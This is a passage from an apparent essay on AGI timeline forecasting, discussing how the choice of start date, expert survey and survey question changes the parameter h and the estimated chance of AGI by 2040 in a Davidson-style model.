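The choice of start date now makes almost no difference, and the latest date doesn't give the highest forecast. Starting later removes failures, but researchers in 2016 and 2019 expected a longer wait than those in 2012 did, and the two effects roughly cancel. In the earlier calculations, the forecast rose steeply as the start date moved from 2012 to 2020 because h was held fixed, as if people in 2020 had been as hopeful about their new methods as people in 2012 were.

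Old surveys can't contain hindsight, so using them is the most direct of the four remedies. But they aren't outside views, because the respondents knew what AI could do at the time and presumably took it into account. Their answers therefore include some of the evidence that Davidson leaves out. The result also depends on the choice of respondents. Using only the most-cited researchers from the first survey would raise h to 38 and lower the chance by 2040 to 21%.

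The choice of survey question affects the forecast more than the choice of start date, and forecasters can still make it with hindsight. Counting from 2017, using the 2016 survey's question about occupations instead of tasks gives an h of 121 and only a 10% chance of AGI by 2040.

A forecaster who has seen the models of 2026 should take them into account rather than stop at what researchers believed in 2012 or 2020. Starting from an old survey gives the forecaster a record of what people believed before that evidence came in, so they can count the evidence once and see how far it moves the forecast.
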